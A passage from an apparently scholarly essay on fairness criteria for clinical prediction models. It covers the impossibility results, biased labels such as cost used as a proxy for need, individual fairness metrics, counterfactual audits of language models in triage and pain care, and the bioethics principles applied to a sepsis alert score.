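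Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the patients in each group with a score of 30%, 30% are in need, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: patients in need have the same average score in both groups.
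- Balance for the negative class: patients not in need have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The two groups above show why. Let *x* be the average score of patients in need and *y* the average score of the rest, the same in both groups. Calibrated scores add up to the number of patients in need, so

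- in A, 200*x* + 800*y* = 200, which simplifies to *x* + 4*y* = 1;
- in B, 400*x* + 600*y* = 400, which simplifies to *x* + 1.5*y* = 1.

Both equations hold only if *y* = 0 and *x* = 1. Prediction would then be perfect, with everyone in need scoring 100% and everyone else 0%.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that the three conditions can hold together, even approximately, only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their medical example is a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men. Any such test will produce probabilities that are systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, or give a higher average score to carriers of one sex than to carriers of the other, or do the same for non-carriers. The same is true of a doctor who estimates the risks herself, so a hospital can't avoid the problem by giving up the algorithm.

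### Which errors should a hospital equalize?

Grote and Keeling, in *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, consider error rates the most promising basis for fairness in medicine, partly because researchers already report false positives and false negatives when they evaluate medical tests. They favour a version called error ratio parity, which they take from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. They interpret it as allowing error rates to differ between groups as long as the resulting harms are fairly distributed. A skin-cancer model could miss slightly more cancers in Black patients and raise slightly more false alarms in white patients, and still be fair if the harms balanced out.

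That requires weighing a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy, and Grote and Keeling leave open how to do it. A missed melanoma can kill, so it would take a great many unnecessary biopsies to do as much harm. It is also hard to see why the Black patients whose cancers the model missed should accept that other people's unnecessary biopsies make the model fair.

Grote and Keeling also raise a broader objection to the criterion they favour, that it is purely formal, and this applies to equal opportunity as well. Neither criterion settles which groups to compare, even though a model that works badly for women may be unjust in a way that one that works badly for golfers is not. Nor does either identify what fairness in medicine is supposed to achieve.

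The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. In medicine, a patient has a claim on a resource if she needs it. This justifies equal opportunity better than consistency does, because the true positive rate is the share of people with a claim whom the score identifies. The criterion fits Broome's account imperfectly, however, because it treats need as yes-or-no. A score that missed 20% of the cases in each group would meet it even if the missed patients were mildly ill in group A and gravely ill in group B.

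Grote and Keeling add that when a clinician makes the final decision, an unfair score matters only through its effect on that decision. If she knows that the score underestimates need in one group and corrects for it, nobody is treated unfairly. But she can only correct a bias she knows about, and errors in the label can hide it.

### When the records miss people in need

Suppose the records for group A are accurate, but only 200 of the 400 patients in need in group B have a diagnosis on file. The other 200 rarely see a doctor, and the records list them as not in need. The developers check the model against these records.

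| | Group A | Group B, on paper | Group B, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| In need | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| In need and selected | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The last column assumes that the score selects none of the 200 patients whose need went unrecorded. If it selected 10% of them, as it does with other patients with no recorded need, the true positive rate would be 45%. In either case, the recorded data satisfy the criterion, but the score misses more than half of the people in need in group B.

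If the score also selects 80 patients in B who have no recorded need, every figure for B matches the figure for A, and the score appears to satisfy equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal predictive value at once. Chouldechova showed that an imperfect score can't do this when base rates differ, but the faulty records make the base rates look the same. A hospital that finds no conflict between its fairness measures may therefore have reason to check its labels more closely. Adjusting the thresholds would not help, because the hospital would calculate them from the same records.

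Hardt and colleagues warn that the target variable may itself be unreliable or biased, and that choosing it takes knowledge of the field. They also prove that their criterion has a limit even when the labels are correct, using an example of two lenders. One lender uses information such as the language a person speaks at home, which helps to predict repayment only because it reveals the person's group. The other uses wealth, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ between groups. Only the first looks like profiling, but outcomes, groups and scores have exactly the same statistical pattern in both cases, so no test based on those three things can distinguish them. The researchers conclude that neither meeting nor failing the criterion proves whether a model is fair. The criterion is a way of finding problems that someone then has to investigate.

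### The cost label at one hospital

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* shows what a bad label does in practice. The paper examines a commercial score at a large academic hospital, using data on primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its extra-care programme. For those above the 55th, it asked their doctors to consider whether the programme would help.

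The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records, so they could compare the model's predictions with how ill patients were. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients but cost only 12% more, so costs understated the difference in illness. Black patients also made fewer outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits, as one would expect of people who have trouble getting ordinary care.

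The researchers used a simulation to estimate the effect on enrolment. They repeatedly swapped a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This produced the earlier estimate that Black patients would make up 46.5% of those receiving extra help. Doctors' discretion seems to have corrected little of the gap, since Black patients made up only 18.2% of programme participants.

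The researchers tested calibration rather than equal opportunity. They compared how ill patients in each group were at the same score, not the share of sick patients that the score found in each group. The lesson about labels applies to both tests. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *RISED* that standard parity checks could not have flagged this model, because it was calibrated within groups and still gave low scores to the patients with the most unmet need. That is true of checks that use cost as the label, but an ordinary calibration check exposed the problem once the researchers measured illness instead, so the fault lay more in the choice of label than in the type of check.

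### What has followed

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that the researchers later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate. It also presents their findings as limited to one algorithm at one medical centre. The data came from one centre, but the researchers describe the algorithm as typical of a class of tools that, by industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

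Routine checking has developed more slowly. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) found that, five years after the study, there was still no agreed quantitative method for it. Some newer proposals address the label and the data directly, and others adapt the error-rate criteria to clinical problems that the original definition fits badly.

*RISED* is a set of tests for a hospital to run before it puts a model into use. It separates equal performance across groups from equity, which it defines as whether predictions track an independent measure of clinical need. Equity is a diagnostic, not a test that a model must pass. Bellibatlu and colleagues applied the tests to seven sets of patient data. In one, with 99,492 records from American hospitals, the model gave almost identical results when the same clinical facts were encoded differently, but its accuracy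 differed widely between subgroups. Shifting the decision threshold also changed up to 49.1% of decisions. A hospital that plans to achieve equal opportunity by moving thresholds should worry that a small adjustment could change which patients get help.

The equity check works only if the hospital has a second measure of need that doesn't share the faults of the first. Laboratory results or patients' own reports of their health could serve. But only people who came in for a blood test have results, so patients who never see a doctor may be missing from both measures.

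In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) look for bias in the dataset instead of adjusting the model or its thresholds. Their metric, AEquity, uses a learning curve, which shows how a model's performance changes as it gets more training data.

Another difficulty is that many clinical models predict when something will happen and not just whether it will. A patient may have a heart attack next year or in fifteen years, and many patients leave a study before anyone knows. Fixing a cut-off, such as five years, turns this into a yes-or-no question, but the result can depend heavily on the cut-off. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, compare pairs of patients instead. Their measure for groups *a* and *b* is

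xCI(*a*, *b*) = Pr(*R*ᵢ > *R*ⱼ | *T*ᵢ < *T*ⱼ, *G*ᵢ = *a*, *G*ⱼ = *b*),

where *R* is a patient's risk score and *T* the time until the event. In words, take a patient from *a* who has the event before a patient from *b*, and ask how often the model gave the patient from *a* the higher score.

Suppose the answer is 85% when the patient from *a* falls ill first but only 60% when the patient from *b* does. The model is then more likely to rank patients from *b* too low. This could happen even if it ranked patients well within each group, so checking each group separately would miss the problem. Wang and colleagues report that their measure detected such biases in cardiovascular risk models where existing measures had not. The measure also partly addresses the objection about mild and grave need, since a model scores better when it ranks the more urgent patient higher.

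None of these measures determines how much inequality a hospital should tolerate. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) cautions that patient populations and the consequences of errors vary across clinical settings, so a criterion that suits one setting may cause harm in another.

### The causes of need

Beauchamp and Childress's fair-opportunity rule applies earlier than any of these measures. Suppose need is twice as common in group B because its members live in damp housing and put off seeing a doctor until they are seriously ill. The equal opportunity criterion requires the score to identify the same share of the 400 patients in need in B as it does in A, regardless of why B has so many.

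The criterion partly accounts for greater need. In the example, it gives 320 places to patients in need in B and 160 to those in A, whereas demographic parity would not account for the difference in need at all. But the criterion is still met when 80 people in B go without the care they need, compared with 40 in A.

Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus make a related point in an article that Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint. If employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer disabled people will be able to repay a loan. A lender can then satisfy equal opportunity by giving everyone who would repay the same chance of a loan, even though this calculation leaves out the applicants who can't repay because of discrimination. In medicine, deprivation often has the opposite effect. It makes people ill, so more of them qualify for help. But the calculation still leaves out people whom deprivation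 keeps from getting a diagnosis, which is the label problem again.

The help that the fair-opportunity rule requires for group B might be better housing, a nearby clinic or more nursing time per patient. It might even be a lower threshold for B, so that the score detects 90% of the cases in B and 80% in A. A hospital that lowered the threshold this way would violate the equal opportunity criterion to follow the fair-opportunity rule.

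Wang and colleagues nevertheless connect error-rate criteria with John Rawls's similarly named principle of fair equality of opportunity. They take the principle to mean that people should have equal chances to succeed regardless of their background, and argue that a model reflects it when patients with similar medical needs have similar chances of being correctly identified. This compares patients only once they are ill, so two equally ill patients may have the same chance of selection even though one would have been healthy had she grown up somewhere else. Selection may not be enough either, since a selected patient who cannot read the programme's printed instructions still counts as a true positive.

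## Individual fairness: similar patients, similar treatment

The equal opportunity criterion protects groups rather than individual patients. A score that finds 80% of the cases in every group satisfies the criterion even if it misses a patient almost identical to one it selects. Ilvento (2019) points out in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* that, under such criteria, a patient who fares badly knows only that someone in another group also fared badly or that someone in her own group fared well.

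Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar outcomes. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) after finding that a model could satisfy demographic parity and still be blatantly unfair to particular people.

### The definition

The definition uses two kinds of distance. The similarity metric, *d*, measures how far apart two people are for a given task, from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who are as different as possible. The other distance, *D*, measures how differently the model treats them. The model *M* gives each person a probability of each outcome, and for any two people *x* and *y* the criterion requires

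*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

One choice for *D* is the statistical distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all the outcomes and halves the total. Suppose two patients are 0.1 apart, and the extra-care model selects one with a probability of 0.70 and the other with a probability of 0.50. Their chances of missing out are 0.30 and 0.50, so the statistical distance is

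½ × (|0.70 − 0.50| + |0.30 − 0.50|) = 0.20.

This is more than 0.1, so the model violates the criterion. The hospital could comply by raising the second patient's chance to 0.60, or by cutting the first patient's chance to 0.60, which would be levelling down.

Two patients are enough to prove a violation of individual fairness, whereas checking for equal opportunity requires error rates for whole groups. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any violation of individual fairness should leave finite evidence, and they treat this as a defining feature.

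The definition also rules out ordinary thresholds. If the hospital selects everyone who scores 50 or more, a patient with 50 is certain to be selected and a patient with 49 has no chance. The statistical distance between their outcomes is 1, the maximum, although the patients are nearly alike. Fleisher (2021), in *What’s Fair about Individual Fairness?*, cites a similar objection from Johnson and Jordan, that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age. To comply, the hospital would need a lottery in which the chance of selection rises gradually with the score. If patients one point apart are at a distance of 0.02, that chance can rise by at most two percentage points per point of the score. Going from no chance to certainty would take at least 50 points, and some less ill patients would be selected ahead of very ill ones.

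Many models can satisfy the criterion, including any model that treats everybody identically. Dwork and colleagues therefore have the decision-maker assign a loss to each possible mistake, then choose the compliant model with the lowest expected loss.

### Two identical charts

Suppose two women have identical charts, but one of them is the sole carer of a disabled child. If she has to go into hospital, nobody else can look after him, and when he is ill she misses her own appointments. A metric that uses only the charts sets the distance between the women at zero, so the model must give them the same chance of a place.

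The criterion expresses formal justice mathematically and has the same gap, because someone must still decide who counts as equal, here by choosing the metric. Formal justice also requires treating unequals unequally, but the inequality only limits how differently the model may treat two people and never requires a difference. If the hospital decides that caring for a child matters and sets the distance between the women at 0.4, their chances may differ by up to 40 percentage points. The criterion would also allow equal chances, or a better chance for the woman without a child.

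The carer gains a claim to a place only by comparison with another patient. Suppose a sicker patient with no dependants has a 90% chance of a place, and the metric sets the distance between her and the carer at 0.05 because they need help about equally. The carer's chance must then be at least 85%. Dwork and colleagues allow such adjusted metrics and compare them to some American colleges' practice of adding points to disadvantaged applicants' test scores. A hospital could build Beauchamp and Childress's fair-opportunity rule into the metric in the same way.

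Whether individual fairness amounts to procedural impartiality, as Ahmad suggests, therefore depends on the metric. The description fits well if the metric ignores everything outside the chart, but badly if the metric takes the child into account, because the model then has to respond to who the patient is.

### Who decides how alike two patients are?

Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator would usually impose the metric, or a civil rights organization would propose one, and that the public could inspect and dispute it. For medicine they mention AALIM, a system that helps cardiologists by using heart scans, heart sounds and doctors' reports to find similar past patients. They acknowledge that it does not yet provide the metric they need. Fleisher doubts that such a system would include the necessary moral judgments about which differences between patients are fair to consider. It would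 presumably find no difference between the two women with identical charts.

Experts could judge pairs of patients directly, but 1,000 patients make 499,500 pairs. Ilvento proves that far fewer judgments can be enough. A "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field, answers mostly easy questions, such as whether patient *a* is more like *b* or *c*. Sorting 1,000 patients by their distance from one reference patient takes on the order of 10,000 such comparisons. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for a small number of patients to set the scale. If *x* is 0.2 from the reference patient and *y* is 0.5, *x* and *y* must be at least 0.3 apart, and the method records 0.3.

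Recording the minimum is safe in that a model that complies with distances that are too short also complies with the true ones. But it makes people look more alike than they are. If the two women are both 0.4 from the reference patient, the method records a distance of zero between them, although the true distance could be as much as 0.8. Adding more reference patients reduces this problem. For the main results, Ilvento also assumes that the arbiter is consistent and never changes her mind, and that if there are several arbiters, they all agree.

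Real people agree much less. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 20 Americans who had served on juries. Each participant rated how likely 200 defendants were to reoffend and decided whether to grant each one bail. Among the defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, some participants granted bail to none, while one granted it to 76.5%.

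The researchers then used three methods to learn a metric from the ratings. The learned metrics matched the participants' relative comparisons significantly better than two standard distance measures did, but were only slightly better at predicting individual ratings. A larger problem is that this approach counts defendants as similar if people think they pose a similar risk, whether or not people think they should be treated similarly. A hospital that asked doctors to rate how ill its patients are would have the same problem, since the two women are equally ill.

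In *Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) ask people which pairs of individuals a model should treat alike, without assuming that the answers fit any metric. The answers can come from a panel of judges or from particular people, so a hospital could ask patients as well as doctors.

### Objections to similarity as a definition of fairness

Fleisher considers individual fairness a useful tool but denies that it defines fairness. A college that rejected every applicant would treat similar people similarly, but applicants who could have succeeded there could rightly complain. One reply is that the policy would be wrong but not unfair. Fleisher answers that nobody would correct a rejected applicant who called it unfair, and that on many accounts fairness requires treatment that can be justified to the person who receives it. Dwork and colleagues'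 method also includes a loss function, which scores how bad each decision is and would usually rule out rejecting everyone. However, the decision-maker may choose that function, and a hospital under financial pressure might score giving a place to a patient who doesn't need it as worse than missing one who does.

Fleisher also argues that the metric depends on prior judgments about fairness, so it cannot be the source of them. He describes two universities whose admissions models both use race. One model has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, who are later more successful, partly because Black students face racism at the university and in the job market. The other model adds points to Black applicants' test scores because they typically have less access to test preparation. Each university could define a metric under which it treats similar applicants similarly, and only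 a moral judgment can distinguish the two cases. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, similarly observe that defining the metric seems to require solving a difficult problem in fairness.

If the metric comes from human judgments, it may also inherit their biases. Averaging many people's answers removes random errors but leaves the errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study by Hoffman and colleagues in which half of a sample of white medical students and residents believed false claims about how Black and white bodies differ. This half rated a Black patient's pain lower. A metric learned from their judgments would place a Black patient near white patients who were in less pain, and the criterion would then require treating the Black patient similarly to them.

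Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common measure. Bridget and Claire apply to a university with the same grades and test scores, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee cannot choose between them. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, and the committee still cannot choose. If its judgments are expressed as distances from an ideal applicant, Bridget must be as far from the ideal as Claire both before and after the retake. But the retake brought Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances can represent the committee's judgments.

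This is probably the least serious of the objections in practice. Ilvento's relaxed version of the method lets the arbiter declare a comparison too close to call, and a committee could treat 20 points as too small to matter. The objection would become serious if the committee were just as undecided after a gain of 100 points.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) treats similarity as a measurement problem. Nobody can observe how similar two people are, so developers must infer it from things they can observe, much as health systems infer need from cost. Jacobs and Wallach add that similarity is an essentially contested idea, which people understand in different and sometimes conflicting ways. They criticize Dwork and colleagues for writing that the similarity metric may reflect the best approximation "as agreed upon by society", because the phrase obscures how hard it is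 to state and test the assumptions involved.

In a hospital whose records miss people in need, a metric based on recorded diagnoses would treat a woman with undiagnosed heart failure as similar to healthy people. The criterion would then require the model to give her about the same chance of a place as them.

### The apparent conflict with group criteria

In the previous section, a hospital achieved equal opportunity with a threshold of 50 for one group and 42 for another, so two patients who both scored 45 could get different decisions. If the metric compares patients by their scores alone, this violates individual fairness.

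Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that such conflicts come from unstated assumptions about why groups differ. Suppose a college concludes that adversity lowers one group's admissions test scores by an average of 100 points. It can then treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from another, and individual fairness will correct for the disadvantage much as a group criterion would. Likewise, if the hospital's score understates need in the second group by eight points, 42 in that group means the same as 50 in the first, so the two thresholds treat equally ill patients equally. If the score is accurate in both groups, the hospital has to explain what injustice the lower threshold is meant to correct.

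The eight-point adjustment works well when the score is wrong by the same amount for everyone in a group. It works less well when members of the group differ, because a patient who has always had good access to care would get the adjustment without needing it. Jacobs and Wallach think the conflict is real because individual and group fairness express different views of what fairness is. But they and Binns agree that the dispute is about moral assumptions and that mathematics alone cannot settle it.

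Binns also questions whether individual fairness treats people as individuals. Legal philosophers use "individual justice" for the idea that each case should be assessed on its own facts, without generalizing from earlier cases. A model that satisfies individual fairness still generalizes, because everyone with the same recorded features gets the same result. In effect, it sorts people into very small groups, and the two women with identical charts are in the same one. Individual justice would require someone to look at information the model lacks, which is one reason to keep a person involved in the decision.

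### Changing only the patient's description

Researchers can test a simple case of individual fairness without building a full metric. They give a language model a clinical case, change only the patient's race, sex or income, and compare the recommendations. If the changed detail does not affect which treatment is right, the distance between the two patients is zero and the recommendations should match.

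Omar and colleagues ran a large test of this kind, published in *Nature Medicine* and described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), they compared these recommendations with doctors' judgments and with each model's own answers to cases with no background given.

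*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes the results for nine models, all of which showed the same patterns. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For LGBTQIA+ patients, recommendations for mental health assessments rose roughly six- to sevenfold. The models were significantly more likely to recommend advanced imaging for patients with high incomes.

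Other tests have found differences. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* examined three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested more transfers for uninsured patients and less pain medication for women. *Socio-Demographic Bias in Large Language Models Alters Ethical Decision-Making in Healthcare* is closer to principlism. It gave nine models 100 scenarios, each requiring a choice between two conflicting principles drawn from the usual four principles plus utilitarianism. Each model answered with and without a description of the patient, using 53 descriptions in all, and the descriptions changed some of the choices.

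Young and Matthews found a very different result for pain care. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of acute pain and 50 cases written by clinicians, with patients of four races and both sexes. Some versions stated race and sex, and others suggested them only through a name. Across 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient, no difference remained after correction for the number of comparisons. All the differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker because an earlier part of the study, with four models, could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

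The two results may be compatible, because Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, while Omar and colleagues also varied income and housing. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage that fits this explanation. In that audit, mentions of homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance status did not.

Young and Matthews also found that the choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. Individual fairness does not address this variation because it only compares how a single model treats similar patients.

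#### Random variation

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, which complicates these tests. Suppose a model recommends an opioid half the time, whatever the patient's race. If researchers ask once about a Black patient and once about a white one, the two answers will differ half the time, even though the probabilities are identical and the model satisfies the criterion.

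Bellibatlu and colleagues, in work that Young and Matthews cite, found that six models changed their decisions at rates from 2.5% to 23.7% when the prompt stayed the same. In a separate audit of five models for emergency triage, changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers. The two sets of figures come from different tasks, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they show that some changes that look like bias may be random. Researchers need to run each version of a case enough times to estimate the probabilities that the criterion compares.

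#### How these tests differ from the full criterion

The tests cover only pairs of patients who are identical apart from the changed detail, so a model could pass and still treat two patients with slightly different charts very differently. A score that never receives the patient's race would pass a test that changes only race, even if it had learned from cost data to rank Black patients below equally ill white ones. Researchers also usually report average differences across many cases, so a model that overrated a Black patient's pain in one case and underrated it in the next might show no difference, even though it violated individual fairness both times.

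The tests still depend on a judgment about which details are relevant. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which changes patients' gender and name in emergency cases, leaves out pregnancy and conditions such as prostate complaints, where the change would be clinically implausible. Other details are harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds a single phrase to each case, such as a note that the patient needs an interpreter. Needing an interpreter should not affect how urgently a patient needs a doctor, but it should affect the care she receives. A doctor might also have good reason to admit a homeless patient with pneumonia but send a housed patient with the same illness home to rest.

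Fleisher raises a related objection to methods that require a model to give the same result whenever a sensitive detail changes. Individual fairness allows a metric that takes group membership into account to correct for a disadvantage, but these methods do not. If a hospital's score understated one group's need and the hospital used a lower threshold for that group, it would fail such a test, although it could satisfy individual fairness with a suitable metric.

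Researchers could use the same design to test whether a model's output changes when it should. They could add a note to one of the two identical charts that the patient is the sole carer of a disabled child. If the hospital considers this relevant to who needs extra care, the same output for both women would be an error.

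## What each of the four principles asks of a fairness criterion

Whether a patient's duty to care for a child should affect her place in a programme is a moral question. A hospital that wants guidance will probably turn to the four principles, because its clinicians already know them. The best-known adaptation of them to AI adds a fifth principle.

### Explicability

In 2018 Luciano Floridi and colleagues assessed 20 recommendations on AI for the AI4People initiative. As Heuser, Steil and Salloch recount in *AI Ethics beyond Principles* (2025), the initiative proposed the four principles of bioethics together with a new one, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for how it works. Floridi and colleagues regard explicability as an enabling principle because nobody can judge whether a model helps or harms patients without some idea of what it does.

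A much-discussed model predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that a hospital could admit them and treat the rest at home. It learned from past records that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had indeed died less often, but only because doctors had sent them to intensive care for aggressive treatment. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent such patients home. Finding this fault required examining what the model had learned. Error rates calculated from the same records would not have revealed it, since most of the patients with asthma did survive.

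Ursin and colleagues agree that medical AI should be explicable but argue that the original four principles already require it. Patients cannot give informed consent without an explanation, developers cannot prevent harm with systems that nobody can check, and justice requires that patients be able to appeal on equal terms. Cortese and colleagues add that if explicability matters only for the sake of other principles, it is a condition for applying them, not a principle. Defenders of explicability as a fifth principle reply that a principle need not be an ultimate moral norm. On one reading of Beauchamp and Childress's early editions, the four were "mid-level" principles that people with different moral theories could accept, and explicability could qualify in the same way.

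Critics also see a double standard, because doctors often cannot explain their own decisions either. Defenders answer that a doctor's training and professional norms can be examined even when her reasoning cannot. But training and norms explain what doctors typically do better than they explain one doctor's odd decision.

A large review seems to support keeping to four principles. Gorelik, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics of AI in healthcare*, sorted the ethical issues in 227 papers and found that all of them fitted under the existing principles. They put transparency under respect for autonomy and accountability under justice, which covers both halves of explicability. But they had started with the four principles as their categories, and categories this broad can include almost any issue. The result is also compatible with Clouser and Gert's complaint that the principles are merely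 names for collections of issues.

For fairness, whether somebody examines the model matters more than which principle requires the examination. Heuser and colleagues, drawing on work by Brent Mittelstadt, note that medicine has shared aims, licensing boards, ethics committees and a duty to put patients' interests first, which help turn principles into practice. AI development has few equivalents. A developer can therefore endorse all four principles without answering to anyone for how she interprets them. Guidelines on AI also give much less attention to autonomy than bioethics does.

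### The principles applied to a sepsis score

In *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) note that the principles were meant to guide clinical care, and that researchers have hardly studied how they could inform model development. The paper applies beneficence and non-maleficence mainly to groups of patients. This is a considerable change, because a doctor ordinarily owes these duties to the individual patient being treated, whereas whoever sets a model's threshold affects thousands of people they will never meet.

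Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment can save lives. An early warning score estimates each patient's risk from vital signs and laboratory results and alerts a response team when the risk passes a threshold. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and 100 in each group develop sepsis. The score is less accurate in group B, perhaps because the training data included few patients like them. Chen and colleagues cite a real example, a kidney-injury model that performed worse in women, who made up only 6.38% of the patients in its training data. The numbers below are invented.

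| Per 1,000 patients | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, standard threshold | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Group A, raised threshold | 80 | 20 | 45 |
| Group B, standard threshold | 70 | 30 | 90 |
| Group B, lowered threshold | 80 | 20 | 135 |
| Group B, very low threshold | 90 | 10 | 360 |

#### Justice

To apply the principle of justice, the hospital has to decide which patients count as equals and what they should equally receive. Under the equal opportunity criterion, all patients with sepsis count as equals and should have the same chance of an alert. The standard threshold fails this criterion because it finds 90% of sepsis cases in A and 70% in B.

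But an alert helps only if someone acts on it. The hospital could instead compare the share of septic patients in each group who received antibiotics in time. If patients in group B are more often on wards with too few nurses at night, they could do worse on that measure even if the score detected every case.

The hospital also needs to know who belongs to which group. Chen and colleagues note that Canada and France do not record race and ethnicity in their national health databases, so researchers cannot use those data to look for racial disparities.

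#### Non-maleficence

A missed case of sepsis can be fatal. A false alarm may lead to blood tests and unnecessary antibiotics, and it takes the team away from other patients. Too many false alarms may lead staff to ignore the alerts, which puts later patients with sepsis at risk.

Whether a false negative or a false positive does more harm depends on the disease and the treatment. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of rabies, where doctors proceed with treatment even after a negative diagnosis because missing a case would be so harmful. In breast screening, by contrast, overtreatment can mean unnecessary surgery. The two errors also differ greatly in harm when a model predicts whether a patient would want resuscitation.

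Neither equal opportunity nor equalized odds accounts for the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, so a hospital could satisfy either criterion without assessing how much harm the errors do.

#### Beneficence

Researchers who evaluate clinical prediction models often do this weighing with a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = cases found − *w* × false alarms,

usually divided by the number of patients. The weight *w* expresses how bad a false alarm is compared with how good it is to find a case. If the hospital thinks a patient is worth checking when her risk of sepsis is at least 10%, it accepts nine false alarms for each case found, so *w* is 1/9.

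At the standard threshold, the net benefit per 1,000 patients is 90 − 90/9 = 80 in group A and 70 − 90/9 = 60 in group B. Lowering the threshold in B raises its net benefit to 65. The very low threshold finds more cases but produces so many false alarms that the net benefit falls to 50.

Beneficence requires that the score do more good than harm in each group. Equal error rates do not guarantee this. A score that found 30 cases and raised 360 false alarms in each group would satisfy equalized odds, but its net benefit would be −10 in both, so both groups would be better off without it. Beneficence also does not require equal net benefit. If sepsis were twice as common in B, a score with the same error rates in both groups would do more good there because there would be more cases to find.

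The formula assumes that an alert helps a septic patient, but it may not if the nurses had already noticed that she was ill. *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning* (Starke, De Clercq and Elger, 2021) proposes judging medical models by whether they improve patients' outcomes, because the recorded diagnosis may be unreliable. Its example is schizophrenia, which American doctors diagnose much more often in Black patients than in white patients with similar mood symptoms. A model could match those diagnoses perfectly and still lead to the wrong treatment. The hospital would have to measure outcomes separately in each group, since a score that helps patients on average may not help every group.

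#### Respect for autonomy

A hospital cannot practically ask patients for consent each time the sepsis score updates, and many people with sepsis are too confused to consent at all. The hospital can still tell patients on admission that it uses the score. A patient who is able to decide can refuse the tests or treatment that follow an alert.

The hardest case is a patient who is getting worse but whose score is too low to trigger an alert. If her husband can see that she is getting worse, he needs a way to bring a doctor to her bedside despite the score. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in the European Union have a right to an explanation of decisions based on an AI system's output. That right may not help him, because he may not know that there was a score, and perhaps nobody on the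 ward thinks of a missing alert as a decision.

Neither equal opportunity nor individual fairness measures whether patients can challenge a result. Von Kügelgen and colleagues have proposed a criterion that comes close, which Heinrichs discusses in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?* It compares how hard it would be for people in different groups to get a decision changed. If the husband needs an interpreter and none is on duty, this is harder for him than for a relative who speaks the doctors' language.

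#### What the hospital still has to decide

A hospital that accepts all four principles must settle several things before it can test the score for fairness:

- which groups to compare, and what to do about patients whose group nobody recorded;
- what counts as sepsis, and how early an alert must come to count as a success;
- how many false alarms are acceptable for each case found;
- how well the score must work in every group, and how large a gap between groups is tolerable;
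- who can overrule the score, and how patients and relatives can reach that person.

Equal opportunity requires only that the gap in true positive rates between groups be zero. Individual fairness leaves most of the decisions to whoever designs the similarity metric.

### Equality by missing more cases

Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold for group B until the score finds 80 of the 100 cases there, but goes no lower because a very low threshold would cause too many false alarms. The score still finds 90 cases in group A, so the hospital raises the threshold for A until it finds only 80 there too. Levelling down in this way satisfies equal opportunity, but the score now misses ten more patients with sepsis in A, and the change in A helps nobody in B.

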